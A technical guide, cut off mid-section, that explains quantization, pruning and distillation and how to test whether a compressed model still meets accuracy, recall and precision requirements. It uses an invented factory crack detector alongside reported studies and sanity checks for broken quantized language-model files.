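# How to check that a compressed neural network still does its job

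## What compression does to a network and how classifiers are scored

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller, so that it needs less memory, energy or time for each answer. Developers compress networks to fit them on phones, cameras and factory controllers, and to run large language models more cheaply in data centres. The main techniques are quantization, which stores the network's numbers in fewer bits; pruning, which removes some of those numbers; and distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs. All of them produce a network that differs somewhat from the original, so someone has to check whether it is still good enough for its task.

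Below, the *original model* is the uncompressed network and the *compressed model* is the smaller version that will be used. An invented example accompanies the real studies. A manufacturer photographs every metal part on a production line, and a network sorts the photographs into "cracked" and "sound". The manufacturer wants to run the network on a small computer beside the conveyor belt, but the original model is too big for that computer.

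### Weights, activations and class scores

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions. Its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with an input of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5, which multiply to give 1.0. Multiplying two such results by weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and adding them gives 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. Real networks do this over many layers, each using the results of the one before. Those intermediate results are the *activations*, and unlike the weights, they change with the input.

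A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into fixed categories, or classes. Its last layer produces one number for each class, the *class score*, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

The size of a network's file depends on the number of weights and the bytes used to store each one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has eight billion weights, which take up roughly 15 GB at two bytes each. Sana Fayyaz of Red Hat, a software company, reduced it to 8.0 GB by storing most of the weights in one byte each. Compression can also improve speed and energy use. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) estimate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication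 by a factor of 16.

### Rounding four weights by hand

Quantization replaces each weight with a whole number and keeps one extra number, the scale *s*, for converting back. In the simplest common scheme, with *b* bits per weight, the steps are:

s = (largest weight, ignoring sign) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

stored integer = weight / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

recovered weight = stored integer × s

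The divisor is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, for software that runs networks on small devices, uses this form for weights, with integers from −127 to 127.

Suppose four weights are 0.82, −0.44, 0.19 and −0.05. The largest is 0.82, so the scale is 0.82 / 127 = 0.00646 at 8 bits and 0.82 / 7 = 0.117 at 4 bits.

| Weight | 8-bit integer | Recovered | Error | 4-bit integer | Recovered | Error |
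|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 127 | 0.8200 | 0 | 7 | 0.8200 | 0 |
| −0.44 | −68 | −0.4391 | +0.0009 | −4 | −0.4686 | −0.0286 |
| 0.19 | 29 | 0.1872 | −0.0028 | 2 | 0.2343 | +0.0443 |
| −0.05 | −8 | −0.0517 | −0.0017 | 0 | 0 | +0.0500 |

At 4 bits, the largest error is about 18 times bigger and the smallest weight is rounded to zero. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, but the step, which equals the scale, is 18 times wider. A developer can narrow the step by choosing a range that leaves out the largest weights. The scheme then sets those weights to the end of the range, which causes clipping error, so choosing the scale means balancing rounding error against clipping error.

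The largest weight sets the rounding step for every weight that shares its scale, so the number of weights sharing a scale matters a great deal. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, rounded the weights of Laya, a text classifier with 421 million parameters, and counted how many of its 1,494 test answers changed. At 8 bits, with a separate scale for each output channel (roughly, each row of a weight matrix), 7 answers changed, or 0.47%. At 4 bits, 9.6% changed with a scale per channel, 5.5% with a scale for every 32 weights, and 76% with a single scale for each whole matrix. Knowing only that a model is 4-bit evidently doesn't predict much about how many answers will change. The test items were synthetic, but that matters little here because comparing two models' answers needs no labels.

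Rounding to 8 bits isn't always safe either. Nagel and colleagues report that MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, fell from 71.72% accuracy to 0.12% when they rounded it to 8 bits with one scale per matrix, the simplest method. This happened because the network's channels have weights of very different sizes. Giving each channel its own scale brought accuracy back to 70.65%.

### From rounded weights to changed answers

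Suppose the four weights above feed the "sound" score in the invented crack detector, and that for one photograph of a cracked part they multiply activations of 1, 1, 2 and 1. The original "sound" score is 0.82 − 0.44 + 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.71. It becomes 0.704 with the 8-bit weights and 0.82 with the 4-bit weights. For simplicity, let the "cracked" score be 0.76 in all three versions. The original and 8-bit models classify the part as cracked, but the 4-bit model classifies it as sound, so the cracked part goes to a customer. If the "cracked" score had been 3.0, neither compressed model would have changed the classification.

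Real layers add up thousands of products rather than four, but the errors largely cancel because rounding pushes some weights up and others down. In a sum over 4,096 weights (the number per channel in Llama 3.1 8B) with every activation equal to 1, the worst case is that each weight is off by half a step in the same direction, which makes the sum off by 2,048 steps. If the errors are independent and spread evenly within half a step either way, the typical error is √4096 × s/√12, or about 18 steps. With the scales from the table, that is 0.12 at 8 bits and 2.2 at 4 bits.

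The errors don't cancel out when they are mostly in the same direction. This was part of the trouble with MobileNetV2. Nagel and colleagues estimated the average shift in each layer's output and subtracted it, and that correction alone raised the 8-bit model's accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%. Errors also pass from layer to layer, since each layer's slightly wrong output is the next layer's input.

Whether compression changes a network's answer depends on how far the scores move compared with the *score gap*, the distance between the highest and second-highest score. If the gap is more than twice the largest change in any score, the answer always stays the same. Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, rounded the weights of a small network to 6 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell by only 0.29 points, but 5.3% of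 all answers changed, and 24.5% changed among the images where the original network's gap was smallest. The original network was right only 70% of the time, and a model that is wrong that often probably has more near-ties than a good one, so the 5.3% should not be generalized to other models. The concentration of changes among images with small gaps is the more general finding.

### Calibration data, and training with rounding in the loop

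Unlike weights, activations aren't known until the model runs. To round them too, a developer usually passes a small sample of inputs, called the *calibration data*, through the network and records the range of values in each layer. The sample needs no labels, and Nagel and colleagues find that 500 to 1,000 images are usually enough. Some methods also use it to choose how to round the weights. GPTQ, which Fayyaz applied to Llama with 512 text samples, rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. It uses the calibration data to estimate which weights can be adjusted without much harm.

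Activations are often harder to round than weights, because a few of them can be enormous. Fayyaz gives the example of four activations, 1.32, 0.75, 0.91 and 153.0, that share one scale. At 8 bits they become 1, 1, 1 and 127, which erases the differences among the first three. When Khan and Tiwari rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, with ranges computed as the model ran, 30% of Laya's answers changed. Leaving one kind of layer unrounded cut that to 2.9%.

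Calibration data also has to resemble the data the model will process in use. If the manufacturer calibrates the crack detector only on daytime photographs, the recorded ranges may not fit photographs taken on the night shift.

The methods so far are all *post-training quantization*, in which rounding happens after the network is trained. The alternative, *quantization-aware training*, continues training with the rounding switched on. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, rounds them each time it computes an output, and applies the corrections from training to the full-precision copy. Without that copy, most corrections would be too small to move a weight to the next rounded value and would be lost. Ordinary training also gets no signal through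 rounding about which way to move a weight, because a small change in the weight almost always leaves its rounded value the same. The common remedy is to treat rounding as if it had done nothing when computing the corrections.

Quantization-aware training takes more computing than post-training quantization and usually needs labelled data, but it tends to be worthwhile at low bit widths. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Nagel and colleagues measured MobileNetV2's accuracy at 69.21% after post-training quantization and 70.17% after quantization-aware training, against 71.72% for the original. But further training can also move the model away from the original's behaviour. On a subset of CIFAR-10, Kiseleva trained a network with 4-bit rounding while explicitly pulling its scores towards the original model's. The network passed the accuracy criterion but answered differently from the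 original on 16.7% of test images.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning usually starts from the idea that small weights matter least. The basic method, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes it, ranks the weights by size, removes the smallest and then trains the network a little more to recover accuracy. Removing a weight generally means setting it to zero. This does not by itself make the network faster, because the zeros are scattered through the matrix and ordinary hardware still multiplies by them. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) contrasts this with structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, filters or layers and leaves a smaller, regular network that standard chips can run quickly. Structured pruning is coarser, and its effect depends heavily on which parts are removed. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the last 6 of Laya's 28 main layers, 0.74% of its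 answers changed, but deleting only the first layer changed 70%.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, on the outputs of the large one, the teacher. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard quantity that training tries to make small:

L = α · CE(y, p_S) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the student's probabilities p_S favour the correct label y. The second, the KL divergence, is small when p_S is close to the teacher's probabilities p_T. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. The temperature τ flattens the probabilities before the comparison, so that classes the teacher rates as unlikely have more effect on the loss. If the teacher rates a part 70% sound and 30% cracked, the student learns more from those probabilities than from the label "sound" alone.

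Khan and Tiwari tried this on a 16-layer version of Laya. Before any retraining, 44% of its answers on familiar kinds of test item differed from the original's. Two passes of distillation reduced that to 8.6%, and the same amount of training on ordinary labels reduced it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from retraining itself and only a little from the teacher.

Developers can combine the techniques, for instance by distilling first and quantizing the student.

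### Accuracy, recall and precision

A tester scores a classifier on a *test set*, a collection of inputs with known correct answers that were not used in training, in calibration or in any choice about how to compress. The tester runs the model on each input and counts the results in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Here are the counts for the invented crack detector on 1,000 parts, 50 of them cracked.

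| True condition | Original: "cracked" | Original: "sound" | Compressed: "cracked" | Compressed: "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked (50) | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Sound (950) | 15 | 935 | 10 | 940 |

*Headline accuracy* is the share of all items that the model gets right. The original model scores (45 + 935) / 1,000 = 98.0%. A model that answered "sound" every time would score 95.0% on the same parts while missing every defective one.

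*Recall* for a class is the share of its true members that the model identifies. The original identifies 45 of the 50 cracked parts, so its recall is 90%. *Precision* is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. The original classifies 60 parts as cracked, and 45 of them are, so its precision is 75%. Missed cracks lower recall and false alarms lower precision, and their consequences usually differ. In the factory, a false alarm means that a good part is inspected again.

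Now the compressed model. Its accuracy is (40 + 940) / 1,000, again 98.0%. Its precision on cracked parts has risen to 80%, and its recall has dropped to 80%, so it lets through twice as many cracked parts as before. Accuracy cannot register this because it is an average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is:

original: 0.05 × 0.900 + 0.95 × 0.9842 = 0.980

compressed: 0.05 × 0.800 + 0.95 × 0.9895 = 0.980

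One in twenty parts is cracked, so a ten-point drop in accuracy on cracked parts lowers overall accuracy by half a point, and a gain of about half a point on the sound parts cancels it. The main difficulty in checking a compressed model is that overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on each class changes. Overall accuracy can even rise. Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 6 bits, with a scale for every 32 weights, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 87.6% while 23 of its 1,494 answers changed.

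## Deciding what the compressed model must achieve

A compressed inspection model can keep the original's overall accuracy while missing twice as many cracked parts, so a developer has to decide which measures matter before testing. The developer needs to check both *likeness*, meaning how closely the compressed model reproduces the original's outputs, and *adequacy*, meaning whether it does the task well enough to use. People often treat these as the same thing, partly because comparing two models' answers takes little effort.

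### Likeness and adequacy can come apart

A compressed model can copy its original faithfully and still be inadequate if the original was poor. If a crack detector finds only 60 of every 100 cracked parts, a compressed version that gives the same answer on every photograph also finds 60, and comparing the two reveals no problem. In a real case reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), the language model Mistral-7B solved 34.2% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and a quantized version solved 37.2%, a difference that Verma treats as noise. Compression did no visible harm, but both versions failed more than 60% of the problems, so neither suits a team that needs dependable code.

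Matching the original and doing the job can also be different things when the original is good. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, trained a small network to drive a simulated robot car and compressed it in nine ways. Each version drove each of five courses eight times, from plain lane following up to a loop with pedestrians and a stop sign. They also measured how closely each version's driving commands matched the original's. An 8-bit version of the full-size network failed this likeness check but passed all five courses. Two other 8-bit versions, both built from a pruned network, failed the courses with stop signs. One stopped correctly and then never moved again. The other drove through the stop line in four of eight runs on one course and seven of eight on the other. Choosing by likeness would have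 favored this last version.

This result comes from one simulator and a very small network (6,210 weights after pruning), so it is weak evidence of how often likeness misleads. Driving is also a hard case, because each command changes the car's next input and a small error near a stop line can grow. A crack detector's answer on one photograph doesn't affect the next one, so I expect likeness to be a better guide there.

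Even without that feedback, likeness may not yield a usable limit. *Proxy Metrics Can Hide Downstream Collapse* (2026) tested compressed versions of Cellpose-SAM, a network that outlines cells in microscope images, on 245 images. When the researchers rounded the activations throughout the network, one measure of likeness stayed at the same failing level regardless of the number of bits. Two others varied, but no value of either made sense as a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable.

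Sometimes the right requirement is that the compressed model behave like the original. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) uses the validated original's behaviour as the specification for space robots that interpret spoken or written commands.

Requiring the compressed model to match the original makes sense when someone has tested the original at length, because some of that evidence also applies to a close copy. It makes much less sense when nobody has checked the original against the task.

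### Naming the build and the device

Requirements need an object, so the developer first writes down exactly which file will run, with what software and on what machine. A label such as "4-bit" is not enough, as the wide differences among Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit versions showed. Verma recommends recording:

- the original model and its revision
- the quantization method, the calibration data and any layers left unrounded
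- the software that runs the model, with its version
- the hardware

Compression can also affect the same model differently from task to task. Verma compared the language model Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version, which scored 0.70 points lower on general-knowledge questions, 0.61 higher on school mathematics and 3.04 lower on HumanEval, a difference of five problems out of 164. The test ran only once, so the small differences may be noise. Verma's notes don't include the calibration data or the exact revision of the compressed file, so nobody can reproduce the test exactly.

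The software that runs a model can change its results even when the weights stay the same. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's score on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running language models. Some processors also undo the compression by converting 16-bit numbers back to 32 bits without warning, so Irfan and colleagues accepted their 16-bit driving model only after confirming that it ran in 16 bits. Ferrara similarly complains that audits of language models can examine a different build from the one that ships.

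The list should include limits on size and speed, since those are the reason for compressing. In the driving study, the 8-bit version of the pruned network ran about 1.5 times as fast as its 32-bit source, but its file was larger, because the extra information stored with such a tiny network outweighed the savings. The 16-bit version halved the memory for weights but ran 26% slower. According to *QuIDE* (2026), there is no standard way to trade size, accuracy and speed against one another. A developer can avoid much of that problem by treating size and speed as conditions to meet. In the invented factory, the model must fit in the conveyor computer's 2 GB of memory and answer within half a second, and being smaller or faster than that does not make up for missed cracks.

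Any later update counts as a new build. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* calls for full acceptance testing after each update, because an update regenerates the weights throughout the compressed model.

### From the cost of errors to acceptance limits

An *acceptance limit* is a figure that the compressed model must reach and that the developer fixes before testing. Each limit should come from an error that costs something. The invented factory makes 10,000 parts a day, and about 1% of them, or 100, are cracked. A limit on headline accuracy would be no use with cracks that rare, so the manufacturer sets three requirements instead:

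- The compressed model must find at least 85% of cracked parts.
- Its recall on cracked parts must be no more than 3 points below the original's.
- Its precision on cracked parts must be at least 60%.

The 85% target limits how many cracked parts reach the buyer. Each one costs about €40 to replace, and the buyer sends back the whole day's delivery if it contains more than 15. With 100 cracked parts a day, the model must find at least 85.

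The 60% precision requirement comes from the number of false alarms an inspector has time to check. The inspector spends three minutes on each part that the model flags as cracked, so a seven-hour day allows 140 checks. If 85 of those go to real cracks, 55 remain for false alarms, and precision is 85 / 140, or 61%, which the manufacturer rounds to 60%.

The precision limit would be much looser if it were based only on costs per part. A check costs about €2 of the inspector's time and a missed crack costs €40, so a check pays for itself whenever the chance of a crack is above 2 / 40, or 5%. The limit is strict because one inspector can check only so many parts in a working day. With a second inspector, the manufacturer could accept lower precision and probably catch more cracks.

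The precision limit applies only to a line on which about 1% of parts are cracked. Of the 1,000 parts scored earlier, 5% were cracked, and precision is higher when cracks are more common, so the precisions of 75% and 80% measured there can't be compared with this limit. Recall doesn't depend on how common cracks are in the same way, so the earlier test still shows that the compressed model found too few cracked parts, at 80%.

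### How much loss to tolerate

The *tolerated loss* is the largest drop below the original that the developer will still accept. For the crack detector it works together with the acceptance limit:

lowest acceptable recall = the larger of 85% and (original recall − 3 points)

| Original's recall | Lowest acceptable recall | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | Tolerated loss |
| 90% | 87% | Tolerated loss |
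| 87% | 85% | Acceptance limit |
| 82% | 85% | Acceptance limit, which the original also fails |

The 3-point limit comes from comparing the cost of extra missed cracks with what compression saves. On this line, each point of recall lost means one more missed cracked part a day, which costs €40. Compression lets the manufacturer run the model beside the conveyor belt instead of renting a larger computer, which saves €150 a day. A loss of 3.75 points would cancel that saving, so a limit of 3 leaves some margin.

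Either requirement alone would let bad models pass. If the original has 95% recall and the manufacturer checks only the acceptance limit, a compressed model with 86% recall would pass. It would miss nine more cracked parts a day, so the manufacturer would lose €360 to save €150. If the original has 82% recall and the manufacturer checks only the tolerated loss, a compressed model with 80% recall would pass, and the buyer would soon be returning deliveries. In that case the manufacturer should improve the original before compressing it.

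Irfan and colleagues used the same pairing for their driving models. Written for a check where lower is better, such as collisions, a model passes a course only if every check satisfies

q ≤ τ and q − q₀ ≤ δ

Here q is the compressed model's result, q₀ is the original's, τ is the absolute requirement and δ is the tolerated loss. A weakness already in the original counts against compression only if it grows by more than δ, but the compressed model must still meet τ.

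When the original model is very accurate, a small loss in percentage points can mean a large relative increase in errors. A fall in recall from 99.5% to 98.5% is only one point, but it triples the number of missed cracks. A limit on the relative increase is safer in such cases.

Developers of language models use similar rules for each benchmark. In an example from NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, a guide for its testing software, a drop of more than one point on either of two critical benchmarks blocks a release. A developer would still have to work out whether a one-point limit suits the task.

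### Fixing the figures before seeing results

The developer should set every limit before testing any builds. A developer who has tried a dozen builds and found one with 84.6% recall will be tempted to lower the required recall to 84%. Irfan and colleagues fixed every limit before they had any results and changed none afterwards. The developer should also fix the test data and the *decision threshold*, the score above which the model reports a crack, because moving that threshold trades recall against precision. The manufacturer can still change a limit for a reason that comes from the task, such as a new contract with the buyer, but it should then test on fresh data.

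It helps to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026), on quantized models that control robots, sets two figures before testing: a loss small enough to accept and a larger one that counts as degradation. A version is classed as degraded only if its loss reaches the larger figure and the evidence meets a preset standard. Versions that qualify as neither acceptable nor degraded stay unresolved. Failing to detect a loss does not make a model acceptable, especially when the test contains few cracked parts. For the factory, a sensible rule is to keep an unresolved model off the line and test it further.

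### What MLPerf, EASA and the EU AI Act require

The most precise outside accuracy targets come from MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by the industry group MLCommons. Companies often submit quantized models, and the targets keep them from sacrificing too much accuracy for speed. In the *closed division*, where everyone must use the same model, submitters may use calibration data but may not retrain, according to Dell Technologies' account of an earlier round. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists targets as a share of the 32-bit original's score, and MLCommons (2026) describes two levels for YOLO11, a network that finds objects in photographs.

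| Model and task | Original's score | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 76.46% accuracy | 99%, or 75.70% |
| YOLO11 large, finding objects | 53.4 mean average precision | 95%, or 50.7; 99%, or 52.9 |
| 3D UNET, outlining regions in medical scans | 0.8633 mean overlap score | 99%, or 0.8547; 99.9%, or 0.8624 |

Mean average precision combines precision and recall across all object types. For YOLO11, MLCommons treats the 95% level as the default and describes the 99% level as suited to mission-critical uses.

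For GPT-OSS 120B, a large language model, MLCommons sets separate minimum scores of 82.92% on competition mathematics, 74.95% on graduate-level science and 84.68% on programming. The speed tests use different data, so an additional check repeats the science questions while the system runs in its speed-test mode, to guard against measuring accuracy on one configuration and speed on another. These targets come from rounds 5.1 and 6.0. HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported results from the next round in September.

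MLPerf's targets are meant for comparing hardware fairly, and most of them are averages. ResNet-50, for example, may lose 0.76 percentage points of accuracy. Its test data, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of photographs, so getting every photograph in one class wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In principle, a submission could get every photograph in seven classes wrong and still pass. The developer must decide which classes matter and whether the original model was good enough.

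Aviation rules are less numerical and closer to the idea of adequacy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is basing new rules on its published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In a summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. That evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking which version is in use). On a plain reading, a model converted or compressed for an aircraft computer needs its own evidence, and tests of the original alone would not be enough. The developer has to define the operational domain and propose limits that fit the aircraft's safety assessment.

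The rules are still in progress. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

The EU AI Act covers many more industries but is less specific about figures. Article 15 requires *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses and some safety components, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and no tolerated loss. The duty applies to the system the provider puts on the market, so if that system contains a compressed model, the stated accuracy has to be true of the compressed model.

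Those duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components. A detector that only sorts parts in a factory probably falls outside both groups. If so, the manufacturer's limits depend on its contract with the buyer and its own costs.

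## Checking that the compressed file works at all

Measuring a compressed model against the limits a developer has set can be slow. When the newsletter The Kaitchup tested two very large language models for *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, each compressed file took roughly 10 to 20 hours to answer 750 benchmark questions. It makes sense to spend a minute first checking whether the file works at all.

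A compressed file that loads without an error may still be useless. The software that opens it can check the names and shapes of the weight arrays, but not whether the weights make a working model. A classifier with ruined weights still scores every class and returns an answer, and a language model with ruined weights still produces text, sometimes in good English.

### Seven dead builds in the Ollama library

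Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, measured how common such files are in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. The library offers ready-made files, or builds. In August 2026 Patodiya took 15 families of models from the library and tested all 305 builds, from 35 models, that could write code, were labelled with their bit width and were no larger than 8 GB.

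Each build first had to write 15 short Python functions. Patodiya took the tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, and used only those that 23 healthy builds had all solved in an earlier study. Easy tasks suit this check because healthy models fail hard ones too. Fifteen tasks drawn at random from all 164 would have flagged at least one of the 23 healthy builds 94% of the time.

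The screen flagged 39 builds that solved fewer than 9 tasks. A low score can mean the model itself is weak, so Patodiya also compared each build with the median score of the same model's 6-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit builds. Seven builds solved at most 2 tasks where that median was at least 8. On the full set of 164 tasks, six of the seven solved none and the other solved 6.

The seven dead builds were 2.3% of the total and came from three models: four from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two from Llama 3.2 1B and one from Phi-3.5-mini. Builds of one model tend to fail together, so Patodiya prefers to count models, which gives 3 of 35, or 8.6%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights. About one in seven of the library's 48 builds of that kind was dead, although Patodiya picked out this group only after seeing the results. The count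 of seven is a lower bound. Eight other builds solved no more than 16 of the 164 tasks, and seven of those came from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which did badly at every precision, including 16 bits.

None of the seven crashed or refused to answer. One task called for a one-line function that returns the length of a string. The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced unrelated words until it reached the length limit. A 3-bit build of the same model wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what the function does, but left out the function itself.

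### The failed files matched their recipe

An obvious explanation is that something went wrong when these files were made. Patodiya tested that by remaking five of them, leaving out the two Llama builds because Meta's licence restricts access to the Llama weights. Patodiya downloaded the original weights, converted them to the same file format and rounded them to the same level. The files' own records showed no sign of calibration data, so the rebuilds used none. Patodiya then compared every tensor, or array of weights, in each rebuild with its counterpart in the existing file.

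The four Qwen files matched their rebuilds in all 434 tensors and gave byte-identical answers on all 15 tasks. The Phi file matched in all 197 tensors once Patodiya had copied its exact mix of bit widths, which current software sets slightly differently. So the published files were exactly what the recipe produces, and the recipe had produced models that did not work.

Patodiya then added calibration data in the form of an *importance matrix*, keeping the weights, software and mix of bit widths the same. The matrix is a set of statistics on the model's activations as it processes sample text. The quantizer uses it to give more weight to the rounding errors that matter most. The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 164.

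| Build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | No calibration | Calibrated on Wikipedia text | Calibrated on Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 0 | 106 | 113 |
| 3-bit, medium | 0 | 76 | 89 |
| 3-bit, large | 0 | 80 | 86 |

The library's 4-bit build of the same model solves 132 tasks, so calibration recovered much but not all of the lost ability. The small 3-bit build never solved more than 30 tasks with any calibration. Phi-3.5-mini gained less, going from 21 tasks to 37 at the current mix of bit widths. Supplying an importance matrix also changes how the software searches for scales, so the sample text may not account for all of the improvement.

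Each combination of model and recipe needs its own test. The same uncalibrated 2-bit recipe left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working, with 13 to 15 of the 15 tasks solved, so a rule against all such builds would be too strict. File size isn't a reliable guide either. An uncalibrated 4-bit build of the 3B model takes up 1.8 GB and solved all 15 tasks, while the broken large 3-bit build takes up 1.7 GB. The Kaitchup found a similar contrast among much larger models, where broadly the same method kept Qwen3.5 close to its original at 2 bits but left MiniMax M2.5 badly degraded even at 4.

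### The checks, cheapest first

The first check doesn't require running the model. The developer compares the parts listed in the compressed file with the parts of the original. *Does this pack keep what it claims?*, a web tool that reads only a published file's header and settings, covers three ways in which a part can go missing without an error:

- The developer asks the quantizer to leave a part unrounded but uses the wrong name, so the quantizer rounds it anyway. The part that processes images, for instance, is "vision_tower" in some model families and "visual" in Qwen.
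- The software that loads the original has no place for some extra part, so that part never reaches the compressed file.
- A part stays unrounded and nobody declares it. The software that runs the model looks for a rounded version, skips what it finds and leaves random numbers in that part.

The model can still answer ordinary questions in all three cases. The tool only predicts the last fault from the settings, so a developer should confirm it with a question that needs the affected part, such as one about an image.

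The compressed model's *tokenizer* and *chat template* should also match the original's. The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces called tokens, and the chat template wraps each message in the markers that the model saw in training. If either differs, the model receives bad input even if its weights are good. Patodiya tested two community files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that came without a chat template, and they solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

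A wrong template can also go unnoticed. *ggufdoctor*, a free tool for checking templates, comes with a September 2026 survey of the most downloaded files in GGUF, the format that Ollama reads. Of 185 collections whose original model *ggufdoctor* could find, 26 (14.1%) gave the model a different prompt from the original's. Twenty of the 26 differed when the model had to call an external tool. Four differed only then, so an ordinary chat with those four would not show the difference.

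The invented crack detector could fail in the same way during image preparation. If the original was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 and the factory software supplies values from 0 to 255, the first layer gets inputs 255 times too large. The developer can give both systems the same photograph, save the numbers that enter the first layer of each, and compare them. They should match almost exactly.

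Then the developer runs the model and looks for invalid numbers. Computers mark the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number", or NaN. Almost any calculation that uses a NaN also gives NaN, so one NaN in an early layer can make the results of every later layer invalid.

MiniMax's large language model M2.7 had this problem in April 2026. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, investigated after perplexity, a standard score, kept coming out as NaN. It found the fault in 5 of its own 23 files, in 10 of 26 from another publisher and in 1 of 4 from a third. Unsloth's post gives the share as "21%-38% of all GGUFs on Hugging Face", the main site for sharing models, but the counts cover only these 53 files of one model. Some files with fewer than 4 bits worked while 4-bit ones failed. In nearly all the affected files the NaNs began at the 32nd chunk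 of test text, and in one they began at the 311th, so a test with a few short prompts could easily have missed them.

Other faults also appear only with long inputs. A user's bug report, *NVIDIA L40S 'falls off the bus' (Xid 79)*, describes a model that began to print an endless row of slashes once the conversation passed roughly 25,000 to 70,000 tokens. At least one test input should be as long as the longest input the model will receive in use.

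The same run shows whether answers are empty, repeat themselves or continue until they hit the length limit. A script can count all three without anyone reading the output.

In the last check, the developer gives the compressed file a set of questions with known answers, and gives the same questions to a build that works, preferably the original. For the crack detector, the manufacturer might choose 20 photographs that the original classifies correctly by a wide margin, ten of obvious cracks and ten of plainly sound parts, and require 18 correct answers. The set needs both classes so that a broken detector that always answers "sound" gets only ten right. A detector that guesses at random reaches 18 about once in 5,000 attempts, and a working one that gets 99% of such easy photographs right falls short about once in 1,000.

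Comparing against a working build also helps catch mistakes in the test. If both builds fail the same question, the scorer may be at fault. Patodiya's scoring program at first failed every build in the library on one of the 15 tasks, because that task's strict tests ran slowly and could exceed the time limit. Fixing this cut the number of flagged builds from 50 to 39 and left the seven dead ones unchanged.

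These checks are quick. Patodiya's screen took a median of 30 seconds per build on one consumer graphics card. Registries could run it on every file before publication, but none of those in the study documented such a test. Some publishers test their own files. IBM's *gguf* repository describes an automatic check that each converted Granite model downloads, starts and responds, with larger acceptance tests for some models. The basic check catches files that won't start, but Patodiya's seven would have passed it because they all started and responded.

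A pass means only that the model is worth measuring. Patodiya gave 66 of the unflagged builds 49 further tasks, and more where needed, and found that none were dead. But the random part of that sample is small enough that up to 9.9% of the builds it represents could be dead. Degraded models pass more easily than dead ones. The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 screening tasks but only 10 of the 49 further ones, while a 4-bit build solved 28. The crack detector described earlier, with 80% recall, might well get all 20 easy photographs right.

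### Signals that miss dead models

Some checks need no answer key, so a program can apply them to any output. Patodiya tried two, the share of answers that hit the length limit and the amount of repetition. A rule that flagged a build if either figure reached 0.3 caught four of the seven dead builds but also flagged six of the other 298. It missed the three dead builds whose answers stopped at a normal length without repetition, including the one that described the function but never wrote it. A repetition limit low enough to catch any of those three would also have flagged at least 4.4% of the healthy builds.

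*Perplexity* did better. It measures how well a model predicts a piece of existing text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

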